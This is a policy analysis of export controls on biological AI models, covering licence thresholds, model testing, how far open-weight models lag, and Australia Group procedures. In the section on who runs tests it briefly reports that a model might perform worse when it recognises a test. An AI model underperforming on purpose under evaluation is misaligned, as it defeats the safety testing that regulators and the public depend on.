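One possible threshold would require a licence only when a model outscored the best open model by a set margin on a relevant test. BIS's withdrawn entry on model weights had a similar exclusion, but it compared models' overall abilities rather than their biological ones.

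On its own, this threshold does not measure danger. The best model in a harmless field would easily exceed it, and so might a model that does poorly at a difficult task but slightly better than the others. Open models could also improve by more than the margin through a series of smaller steps. Suppose the margin is five points and a developer releases an open model that is four points better than the last one. The release needs no licence, and the new model becomes the baseline. After two more four-point improvements, open models have gained twelve points without anyone needing a licence.

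The expert threshold is the best reason to require an export licence, and the comparison with open models works best as an additional condition. A model would need a licence if it gave trained people substantial help with a new agent and they could not get similar help from an open model. To keep this test from gradually failing, officials could define "substantial help" in absolute terms and review the open models at set intervals.

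By the developers' own assessments, no released model from OpenAI or Anthropic would currently meet the first condition, so the control would be narrow. The main reason to adopt it now is that officials would need the tests and procedures before such a model appears, since they could not recall its weights afterwards. A specialised biological model might also reach the threshold before general-purpose models do, and its developer might have no testing programme.

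### Who would run the test?

The developer is the obvious candidate to run the test because it has the model, the computers and a version without safeguards. But it would lose sales if the score were too high, and it could lower the score without lying, for example by giving the model fewer attempts or less time to reason. thezvi raises the further concern that a model might perform worse when it recognises a test. OpenAI reported more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

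An independent tester can reduce the first problem. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, including a version without biological safeguards, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It found mixed changes in biological ability and no clear jump over earlier models. It also found that an early version, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the checks on DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests.

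Eighteen days is less time than many export licence applications take. But SecureBio was testing a general-purpose model with tests it already had, at the request of a company that cooperated. Designing a fair test for an unfamiliar protein model would take longer, and a developer who expected a licence requirement might be less helpful.

Governments also have some of the necessary expertise. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra says she built up the American government's capacity to test models for national security risks while at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab's results could trigger a licence requirement, other states might want assurance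 that the companies had no influence over those results.

A government tester could also keep the questions secret, which would stop developers from training their models on the answers and avoid publishing a guide to what an attacker needs to know. But an exporter could then no longer classify its own model. It would have to submit the model and wait for a result that it might be unable to check. Allowing an appeal to a second laboratory would make this fairer.

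Even a free test could be a burden for a university group with a small biological model if it delayed publication by several months. Most such models have no plausible connection with weapons. Officials could exempt these models from testing by using compute or training data as a first filter and testing only the models it selects.

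## Whether comparable models are available elsewhere

Refusing an export licence denies a foreign user a model's capabilities only if the user cannot get a comparable model from another source. Export lawyers call the existence of such a source "foreign availability". A narrow control on AI models works best when no such source exists, but one can appear within months because developers keep releasing new open-weight models.

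American law takes foreign availability into account but does not make it decisive. The Export Control Reform Act's statement of policy says that unilateral controls are "generally" less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources, and that the government should limit such controls to protecting specific American interests. A separate section of the U.S. Code directs the Commerce Secretary to set up a process for assessing whether foreign items make a control ineffective.

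### The legal test

BIS already had such a process under an older statute. Part 768 of its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, sets four conditions:

- **Comparable quality.** The foreign item has the characteristics in the list entry and resembles the controlled item in its function, technological approach, performance and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control.
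- **Available in fact.** The destination country produces the item or can get it from a third country.
- **A non-American source.** The supplier is outside American jurisdiction.
- **Sufficient quantity.** There is enough of the item to make the control ineffective.

The conditions make sense for a fermenter, because an American control can still slow a weapons programme if the only foreign manufacturer builds three a year and has a long waiting list. But the quantity condition hardly matters for open-weight models, because one copy of the weights on a public website can supply everyone who downloads it.

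Comparable quality is harder to judge and depends on how the list entry describes the model. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure it calls speculative, and that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24. The two models have similar scores on Epoch's index of general capability, 150.0 for GPT-5 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5. If a list entry covered only models trained with at least 5 × 10^25 operations, Kimi K2.5 would fall below the threshold. An official who read the test literally would then find no comparable foreign item, although users could download one that is nearly as good. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem.

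The requirement that the source be foreign can also mislead. If an American laboratory posts its weights online, people abroad can download them, but the release alone would not meet the requirement because the laboratory is not a foreign source. A French company that hosts a copy might meet it. For a control on models, it makes more sense to ask whether a comparable model is available from any source, domestic or foreign, that the control cannot reach.

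Part 768 might not apply to a biological model. It covers items only to the extent that BIS controls them for national security reasons, and BIS controls most biological items for a separate reason, to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. Parts of it are also badly out of date, such as its list of "controlled countries", which still includes Estonia and Ukraine.

Even where the process applies, the President can keep a control for national security reasons despite a finding of foreign availability, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to remove the foreign source. When an exporter requests an assessment, the Commerce Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide, and a new open model released in that time could change the answer.

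The government has set the foreign-availability provisions aside for software before, when President Clinton exempted encryption products in 1996. Under his order, which appears in the U.S. Code, the Commerce Secretary could consider comparable foreign products but did not have to issue licences because of them. A President could exempt model weights in the same way. This would protect the control from legal challenge, but foreigners could still download comparable models elsewhere.

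### Four places to get a model

Files that people have already downloaded are the most difficult source to deal with. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that open weights "cannot be recalled" once developers release them. Models with open weights include Evo 2, the small version of ESM3, and the general-purpose models in Alibaba's Qwen family, which has passed one billion downloads according to the National Law Review. A new control would do nothing about the versions already released, though it could still cover an improved version that its developer has kept private.

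New open releases from states that adopt the control are easier to restrict, because those states have authority over the developers. American companies publish weights too. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 among open-weight models, and Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares AI models, reports that Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in November. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND calls open biological tools and data more concerning than those of drug companies, which often restrict access already. If a control exempted published weights, as the American entry 4E091 did, the states adopting it would be choosing to leave these releases unrestricted.

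Australia Group members' rules on new releases do not apply to models from states outside the group, the most important of which is China. Leading Chinese open-weight developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. If one of them stopped publishing its weights, users could switch to another company's models.

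Chinese companies do not publish all their models, though. Alibaba, for example, has offered Qwen3-Max only as a service. The Chinese government might also have its own reasons to restrict a model that could help terrorists. In a joint statement with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for technical guardrails on AI in biology and for cooperation against misuse by non-state actors. This is a sign of shared concern, but neither organisation is a government, and the statement does not mention export controls.

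Finally, users can train a model themselves or adapt an existing one. Adaptation is common. The National Law Review reports that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are based on the Qwen family. Qwen is also used in countries outside the Australia Group. K2 Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates, is based on Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION project has moved to a Qwen base.

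General-purpose models may make it easier to replace restricted biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that these models may increasingly be able to approximate parts of such tools from public papers, data and software. This is a forecast, and an approximation may be much worse than the original. Officials would also find an approximation hard to detect. Under part 768, evidence of foreign availability can include catalogues, manuals and technical articles, but someone who builds a model and keeps it private need not produce any of these.

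### How far behind are open general-purpose models?

Researchers usually measure the gap between the best open and closed models in months. They give many models the same tests, combine each model's results into one score, and find when the best closed models first reached the best open model's current score.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that this was slightly wider than the gap of around three months that Epoch estimated in October 2025. The average gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are uncertain, and the intervals for two models released in April overlap, running from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6, an open model, and from 155 to 166 for GPT-5.5.

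When CAISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026, it judged the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a shorter lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public.

CAISI's method works like the scoring of a school exam in which some questions are harder than others. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

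chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

The overall score is a fairly weak guide to ability in biology, because CAISI gave equal weight to five fields and biology is only part of one of them, natural sciences. The models were much closer in that field. On FrontierScience, a test of difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 74% right and GPT-5.5 got 79%. On a software test that CAISI kept private, which involved rewriting a program in another language, they scored 44% and 78%. An open model might therefore be nearly as good at answering a scientific question but much worse at a long practical task.

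CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI also asked it sensitive biological questions and scored whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

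The short estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If this applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the real lag would be nearly eight months, close to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may not run open models at their best.

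The newsletter Interconnects criticises both Epoch and CAISI for testing models in simple set-ups, without the coding software that developers train them to use. It estimates that, since DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, the gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months. The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities in October 2026, and about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

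More direct evidence on biology comes from RAND, where Guerra and her colleagues tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks in 2026. She said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The models' safeguards make little difference, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards.

Guerra's statement is hard to turn into a number of months, and biology tests make small differences between models hard to see. Another RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that many tasks in these tests are no longer informative. Recent gains have been concentrated in the harder tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. Two models could therefore score the same on an easy test even if one were clearly better at the work that officials worry about.

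Open-weight developers rarely supply the evidence needed to compare their models with others. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four testing practices the paper recommends, and most followed none. To find out whether a comparable model is available, an official would often have to download the candidates and test them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

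The comparison with GPT-5 still matters for the choice of threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology when it released the model in August 2025, as a precaution in case it could help novices with known agents. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is about as capable in biology as it is overall, a model at that level has been free to download since April 2026. In that case, a control meant to stop models from helping novices would come too late for those now at that level, though a control meant to stop them from helping experts with new agents would not yet face this problem.

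### Biological models

Epoch's index compares general-purpose models, so biological models need to be compared task by task. On some tasks, an open model is already among the leaders. Anyone can download the largest version of Evo 2, so there is no lag for whatever it can do.

Protein structure prediction shows how quickly others can catch up. In May 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, but did not release the code or weights at first. By early 2025, MIT researchers had released an open model, Boltz-1, and the Chinese company ByteDance had released another, Protenix. Both teams reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's on standard tests. DeepMind had meanwhile made AlphaFold 3's weights available to academics for non-commercial use.

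The lag was well under a year, and one of the two replacements came from a country outside the Australia Group. But both teams had unusually good conditions for copying. DeepMind had published a detailed description of its method, and scientists have shared experimentally determined protein structures in a public database for decades. A model would be harder to copy if a company trained it on its own unpublished measurements and disclosed little about its method.

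The case of ESM3 suggests that a closed biological model can keep an advantage for longer, since its largest version, available only as a service, solves harder design problems than the open one. This comparison could overstate the gap, because the open version may not be the best open protein model for a given task. A narrow control would require comparing models' ability to design a dangerous agent, and neither ESM3 nor AlphaFold 3 is evidence about that.

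### Available to whom?

A model that is available to one user may not be available to another. A state with a weapons programme has the most options because it can buy computers, hire scientists and generate its own data. Many governments could afford the several hundred advanced chips that could train a model like Evo 2 in a few months. Under the legal test, a model that a country can produce itself counts as available there.

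Few states could train a leading general-purpose model. According to the National Law Review, the United States and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Other states mostly depend on what American and Chinese companies release or sell. A control might therefore deny a medium-sized state a closed general-purpose model for some months, but it would probably not stop that state from training a specialised biological model.

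A well-funded non-state group would have more trouble training a large model but could run one. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). CAISI downloaded a compressed version and ran it on chips in the cloud. A group with some money and a competent engineer could do the same.

GLM-5.2 cannot run on an ordinary home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. For someone running a model at home, the lag may therefore be closer to a year than to four months. But GLM-5.2's licence lets companies host it and sell access, so an individual can use it without owning the hardware. The host could choose to refuse dangerous requests.

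Specialised biological models are often small enough for a single user to run. The main obstacle is knowing which one to use and how to interpret its output. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that general-purpose models acting as agents could carry out initial interactions with such tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. The user would still have to do the laboratory work, where most of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed with or without a model.

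### How much time a control could gain

Suppose that a company develops a new closed model today and that an open model of the same ability will appear from outside the controlling states in L months. Governments notice the danger today and need T months to adopt a control. The control cannot affect access before month T, and it is no longer useful after month L, when everyone can download the equivalent. It therefore delays access by at most

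L − T months, or zero if T is larger than L.

The table gives the result for four values of L. The first two are Epoch's and CAISI's estimates for general-purpose models, and the others are hypothetical.

| Lag of open models (L) | Adoption takes 2 months | Adoption takes 12 months | Adoption takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 8 months | 6 months | 0 | 0 |
| 18 months | 16 months | 6 months | 0 |
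| 36 months | 34 months | 24 months | 12 months |

A single government might be able to impose a control within two months by using an emergency rule. Adding DNA synthesiser software to the American control list took about twelve months from the first proposal to the final rule, and international agreement on an unfamiliar item could easily take twice as long. If every new general-purpose model needed its own international decision, an open equivalent would always be available before the control took effect.

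The real delay could also be shorter than L − T. Someone might steal the weights, or the developer might send them abroad before the control begins. If the company did not plan to share the weights anyway, a licence requirement for exporting them would add little. Epoch's four-month lag exists largely because American companies keep their best models closed for commercial and safety reasons, though no list entry requires it.

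### Longer lags and standing rules

A supporter of controls can reply that four months is the wrong figure for the models that matter. Companies compete directly over general-purpose models, and many train on similar public text. Far fewer groups are trying to match a specialised model that predicts one dangerous trait. If the training data came from years of private experiments, or from a secure system like the one Bloomfield and colleagues propose, a competitor might need to repeat the experiments first. A lag of several years is then plausible, although the AlphaFold 3 example suggests it would be unwise to assume one.

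Under a standing rule, governments would agree on a capability threshold once, and any future model that crossed it would need a licence. Adopting the rule would still take T months, but if governments did so before a dangerous model existed, T would be zero for that model and the maximum delay would be the whole of L. Testing would also take time, but the exporter would have to wait for the result before sending the weights anywhere. This is a strong argument for deciding on the rule early, even while no released model meets the threshold.

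For general-purpose models, a standing rule might then gain four to eight months each time. The value of that delay depends on how people use it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could improve their screening, and health agencies could prepare for the new risk. If nobody used the time, the only effect would be that attackers got the same capability a few months later.

The rule might also lengthen the lag, depending on where the best open models come from. The leading open general-purpose models are mostly Chinese, so a rule that China did not adopt would barely change their release dates. In biology, American and European laboratories publish many of the leading models. If their governments required a licence to publish the few models above the threshold, users elsewhere would have to wait until someone outside those states built an equivalent. A rule that exempted publication would not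 add this delay, because the first open copy could come from a state that applies the controls.

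## How the Australia Group decides what its members control

Governments that want common export controls on biological items usually agree on them in the Australia Group, because if only one country controls an item, suppliers in other countries can still sell it.

### Origins and members

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries began controlling exports of such chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers soon tried to evade them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985, according to the Australia Group's *History*.

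The Australia Group at first dealt only with chemical weapons. It added biological items after evidence emerged that biological weapons programmes were obtaining dual-use materials. Brockmann dates this change to 1991, while the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* says the group had made it by 1990. In June 2002 the group extended its work beyond state weapons programmes to terrorists and other non-state actors. A control on AI models could therefore fall within its purpose whether the concern was misuse by a government laboratory or by a private group.

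All 27 EU member states belong to the Australia Group, and the EU has its own vote. The other 15 members are Argentina, Australia, Canada, Iceland, India, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. India, the newest member, joined in 2018.

Neither Russia nor China belongs to the Australia Group. It is the only one of the four main export control regimes without Russia, and Brockmann considers it the least affected by the war in Ukraine, which has hampered the other three. China's absence matters more for a control on AI models because Chinese developers release many open models.

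A country that wants to join must belong to the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, have a working export control system, and make, export or tranship listed items. Every existing member must also agree to admit it, so the United States or India could keep China out. If China were admitted, it could block any new list entry.

Countries outside the group can declare that they will follow its guidelines and lists, and nobody has to approve the declaration. Kazakhstan made one in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025, according to the chair's statement on the latest plenary (Australia Group (2026)).

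States outside the Australia Group also use its control lists. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have suitable export controls. Brockmann reports that most of the states that have introduced controls since then use some version of the group's lists, often by copying the EU's list, which incorporates them. Non-members that have adopted the lists include Singapore and the Philippines. A new entry could therefore affect exporters in countries that had no part in the decision to add it.

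### What members promise one another

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement that is not based on a treaty and imposes no legally binding obligations, as its secretariat explains in *Australia Group*, a chapter in a World Trade Organization guide. Members make a political commitment to follow the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). The published text is a template that begins "The Government of xxx", and each government fills in its own name.

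Under the guidelines, a government should refuse an export if it judges that the buyer intends to use the item in a chemical or biological weapon, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. It should consider, among other things, whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases, whether the buyer can store the item securely, and how good the export controls are in the buyer's country. Secure storage would matter a great deal for model weights, since a thief could copy the file and leave the original in place.

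The guidelines also cover re-export. Before approving an export, a government should satisfy itself that the buyer won't re-export the item or that the buyer's government would control any re-export. Failing that, it should obtain an assurance that nobody will pass the item to a third country without its consent. A government can ask for the same assurance about a file, but would have more trouble checking whether the buyer kept to it.

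Each government makes the final decision on its own licences. It may also use faster procedures for countries with excellent non-proliferation records, so two members can control the same item but treat the same customer differently. In December 2023, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced that it was removing some licence requirements for allied and partner countries, but other members did not have to do the same.

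Members promise to have a catch-all control for unlisted items, and the EU's version follows the group's wording closely. A member could use its catch-all to stop a transfer of model weights today if it knew about the transfer and had grounds for suspicion.

Members also tell one another about the export licences they refuse. Under the no-undercut rule, if one member has refused an export, another may approve an essentially identical one only after consulting the first. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same buyer and the same or similar specifications.

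If Germany refuses to let a company sell a 30-litre fermenter to a particular firm, and the firm then orders a similar machine from an Italian supplier, Italy has to consult Germany before approving the sale. Germany may share what it knows about the firm, but it cannot veto the sale.

The no-undercut rule does not cover refusals under a catch-all. If Germany blocks the sale of an unlisted 15-litre fermenter, Italy can approve the same sale without consulting anyone. The group only encourages members to exchange information about catch-all refusals. Biological AI models are also unlisted for now, so listing them would give members a reason to consult each other that they now lack. The group would also have to decide when two models are "essentially identical", because the current definition mentions only agents, chemicals and equipment.

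### The meetings

The plenary, the group's main decision-making body, meets once a year, usually in Paris. A different member also hosts an intersessional meeting each year, recently in January. The last three were in Berlin, Bucharest and Prague, and the next will be in Bratislava.

Several smaller bodies do most of the detailed work:

- **The New and Evolving Technologies Technical Experts' Meeting** brings together scientists and engineers from the members' governments to discuss developments such as DNA synthesis, automation and, since at least 2024, artificial intelligence. It began as an occasional gathering and later became permanent.
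- **The Implementation Meeting** is where licensing and policy officials negotiate changes to the lists.
- **The Information Exchange** lets members compare assessments of particular countries and of how weapons programmes buy what they need.
- **The Enforcement Exchange** is for customs officers, prosecutors and intelligence officers, who discuss real cases of illegal procurement.

All decisions require consensus, so any member can stop a proposal. However, Brockmann notes that changes agreed in the Implementation Meeting usually don't need further approval from the plenary. An official who wants a new entry therefore has to persuade licensing specialists from the other members, but rarely their ministers.

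Members can also finish a decision between meetings through the "silence procedure". They provisionally accept a change at a meeting and set a deadline, and the change is adopted if no member objects by then. This gives delegates time to check the wording with ministries and industry at home, and a government with no strong view doesn't have to respond.

The dates on the lists suggest that members often use this time. The current list of biological equipment is dated 1 October 2025, about ten weeks after that year's plenary in Sydney. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is dated 12 March, between the Prague meeting in January and the Paris plenary in June.

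Australia chairs the group permanently, runs its small secretariat from the foreign ministry in Canberra, and provides the chairs of the technical bodies. The other regimes depend on volunteers, and some have struggled to find a chair or agree on one. Brockmann credits the permanent chair with preserving knowledge and keeping long projects going, but warns that other members may leave too much of the work to Australia.

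### Getting an item onto a list

The Australia Group has five common control lists, which cover chemical weapons precursors (ingredients), chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The two equipment lists also cover related technology and software.

In 2024 members updated the factors they consider when they add, change or remove an item. According to the published version from the Australia Group, they ask:

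1. whether anyone has used, made or sought the item for chemical or biological weapons;
2. whether it has significant potential for such use;
3. whether a control would hinder the spread, development, production or use of such weapons;
4. whether governments could implement and enforce the control at reasonable cost.

The factors are a guide, and members may consider others. Members can list an item before anyone has misused it, because significant potential for misuse can count by itself. For AI models, the third and fourth factors may be harder to satisfy than the second, because many models are already public and the dangerous ones are hard to identify.

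The biological equipment list includes one entry for software, attached to the entry for machines that make DNA or RNA. It covers software designed for these machines that is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". A stand-alone biological model such as Evo 2 therefore falls outside both this entry and the American one.

The list controls software only where an entry specifically mentions it, and it has no general category for biological software. Its controls on technology are broader and cover information directly associated with any listed pathogen, toxin or machine, as far as national law allows.

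The Australia Group also exempts software and technology in the public domain, even if they are under copyright. Model weights that anyone may download and pass on would normally qualify, but weights available only to approved academics probably would not, because the recipients cannot share them freely.

The exemption for basic scientific research applies to technology but not to software. The list defines this research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, not primarily for a specific practical aim. If members treated model weights as technology, as the United States did in its withdrawn entry, a university might claim the exemption for a model built to study how proteins evolve, but it would have a weaker claim for one built to design a vaccine. If members treated weights as software, the exemption would not apply to either model.

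A different exemption covers software that shops or websites sell without restriction and that users can install without much help. A company that sold a biological model online to any customer might try to claim it. The exemption makes sense for ordinary commercial programs, which a government could hardly keep within its borders, but it does not depend on how dangerous a program is.

### From proposal to law: DNA synthesis software

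The software entry began as an American proposal. In November 2018 BIS asked the public which emerging technologies it should control. It received 36 comments on biotechnology, but none specifically addressed controls on software for DNA synthesisers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the control on 6 November 2020. It explained in *Commerce Control List* (2020) that someone could use the software with a synthesiser to produce a pathogen or toxin without first obtaining controlled genetic material. The software was not then on any Australia Group list, so the United States would have been acting alone unless the group adopted the control too.

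BIS estimated that it would receive no more than 15 extra licence applications a year. It expected some to be for deemed exports, because many American university laboratories already used the software and had foreign students and staff.

Four respondents commented on the proposal. One objected that the words "capable of" might cover a product whose makers designed it for another purpose and did not know what it could do. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed to produce pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow. The same disagreement would probably arise in any discussion of AI models, since developers rarely know everything their models can do. The synthesiser software control covers only software designed for a listed machine, which reduces the uncertainty.

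Another respondent argued that BIS could not use its power over emerging "technologies" to control software, because export law defines technology and software separately. BIS answered that the plural "technologies" in the statute covers goods, software and technology. If this reading is right, BIS could use the same power to control model weights without deciding which category they belong to.

Members considered the proposal at the group's virtual Implementation Meeting in May 2021 and provisionally agreed to add the software. They later confirmed the decision through the silence procedure. BIS added the entry to US law as ECCN 2D352 on 5 October 2021, eleven months after proposing it.

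Once the control was multilateral, BIS could answer a respondent who feared damage to research with allies, because exporters generally don't need a licence to send the software to other Australia Group countries. A new entry need not interrupt most collaboration between members, but it would still affect their work with scientists in countries such as Brazil or Singapore.

### Peptide synthesisers and the pace of national rules

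A more recent addition covers peptide synthesisers, machines that make short chains of amino acids. Drug developers use them, but some toxins are also peptides. The entry applies to automated or partly automated machines that can make at least 1 millimole of peptide (a millimole measures the number of molecules, not their weight). If a machine makes several peptides in parallel, the manufacturer has to add up the capacities of the largest vessels compatible with the machine. A machine with many small vessels can therefore be covered even if no single vessel reaches the threshold.

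The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added these machines to the American list on 23 December 2024. The same rule added a chemical and a toxin and revised several older entries. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg says members had agreed to the changes at "recent meetings", so it is unclear exactly how long the United States took to adopt them.

The peptide entry is a less useful precedent for AI models than the software entry, because its criterion is the output of a physical machine. But it shows that members can agree on a precise threshold for a technology with many peaceful uses.

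Two other American rules help show how long the national stage can take. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* (2020) concerned some precursor chemicals and single-use chambers for growing cells. The bureau's *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015) reflected a merger of two of the group's pathogen lists.

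| Change | Australia Group meeting | American rule | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor chemicals and single-use cultivation chambers | February 2020 | 17 June 2020 | About 4 months |
| DNA synthesiser software | May 2021 | 5 October 2021 | About 5 months |
| Merger of two pathogen lists | November 2013 | 16 June 2015 | About 19 months |
| Peptide synthesisers | Date unclear | 23 December 2024 | Unclear |

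The times for the software and the merged lists include the silence procedure, so BIS took somewhat less time for these than the table shows. The slowest of the changes still took almost five times as long as the fastest, although it mainly reorganised existing lists.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that an Australia Group control becomes multilateral only as individual members put it into law. Until every member has done so, a buyer can look for a supplier in a country that has not yet changed its list. A buyer seeking a fermenter would have to find another manufacturer, but an AI developer with offices in several member states might be able to export the same model from whichever state was slowest to act.

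### Is the group fast enough?

Brockmann, who is affiliated with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives a mixed assessment. He notes that the group has had no major reform in the past ten years, despite the spread of biotechnology and repeated calls for modernisation. Outside observers also complain that it is slow to control emerging technologies. They say this is because it meets only once or twice a year, relies on consensus and lacks high-level political support.

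But he also finds that the Australia Group has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other regimes. The group goes further in its 40th-anniversary statement of July 2025, calling itself "agile and responsive" (Australia Group, 2025). The history of the DNA synthesiser software gives this claim some support. However, the group keeps its deliberations confidential, so outsiders see the entries that members adopted but not the proposals they rejected or never finished discussing.

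Members also have good reasons to be cautious about controlling a new technology. While its technical features are still changing, officials may struggle to find a parameter that stays useful. Members may disagree about the risk, or may not want to hold back their own researchers and companies. Brockmann says that many governments therefore prefer to warn the relevant laboratories and firms and rely on the catch-all until they understand the technology better. But the catch-all helps little with models that developers give to people they don't know.

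Some reforms may be under way. Brockmann presented his ideas to members at the Sydney plenary in July 2025, a month after publishing his paper. In a statement from that meeting, the chair reported progress on revising "key AG policies" but did not name them (Australia Group, 2025). Members also added new items to the lists that year.

Political support for the group is less certain. Brockmann sees signs that the United States is moving away from controls that apply to all countries alike, towards targeted measures it adopts alone or with a few allies. If members divide their experts among several smaller forums, fewer experts will have time for the Australia Group's technical work. This is a particular risk for AI, because the other regimes and these smaller coalitions also have reasons to discuss it.

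Many developing countries see export controls as a way for richer states to keep technology from them. China drew on this resentment in three resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024. No Australia Group member voted for any of them, though one member, India, abstained each time rather than voting against. Kazakhstan, then the only non-member to have formally promised to follow the group's lists, voted for all three.

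## Ways the Australia Group could deal with biological AI models

Members of the Australia Group have discussed AI at each of their last three plenaries, but the group has announced no decision about it. In the group's June 2024 statement, the chair listed AI among five subjects of discussion, alongside DNA synthesis and automation (Australia Group, 2024). In July 2025, the group devoted a sentence to AI, reporting that members had discussed it and "noted both its benefits and risks". It used the same wording in June 2026.

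The discussion may still have changed, because the chair reuses much of the wording every year, as Brockmann points out, and the meetings are confidential. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) described the June 2026 discussion as being about the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, including AI, and did not mention benefits. In both 2025 and 2026 the chair also reported a discussion of controls on intangible transfers, such as sending a file by email. These controls may matter more for models than the sentence on AI, because people usually transfer weights this way.

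The Australia Group's recent lists for biological equipment, chemical equipment, and human and animal pathogens have no entry for AI models. Its *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), dated 27 March, would cover a synthesised gene specific to a listed virus even if a model had designed it, but would not cover the model. The chair reported list updates in June 2026 without describing them, but would probably have mentioned a first entry on AI.

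*As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), an article on the policy website The Strategist, calls for the Australia Group to prioritise its work on AI but does not propose a particular control. Members have at least four options.

### A new entry for model weights

Members could add the weights of certain biological models to the list of biological equipment. They would all have to agree on which models the entry covers and how to test whether a model qualifies. They would also have to decide where to put the entry, because the list has no general category for software and a stand-alone model does not belong to any listed machine.

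Developers could still export a listed model if they had a licence. According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Update to the Australia Group’s Common Control List*, members should refuse a licence when they are concerned that someone might use the item in a weapons programme. Suppose a Danish company wanted to send a listed model to a vaccine maker in Brazil. Danish officials would ask what the vaccine maker planned to do with the model and whether it could keep the file secure. If the answers were good, they would probably approve the export.

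The new entry would be a political commitment for every member, and companies would have to comply once their governments had changed the law. Any single member could block it. Even if every member agreed, the Danish company could avoid the licence by publishing the weights, because the controls exempt material in the public domain. Removing that exemption would restrict scientific publication, which some governments might refuse to do.

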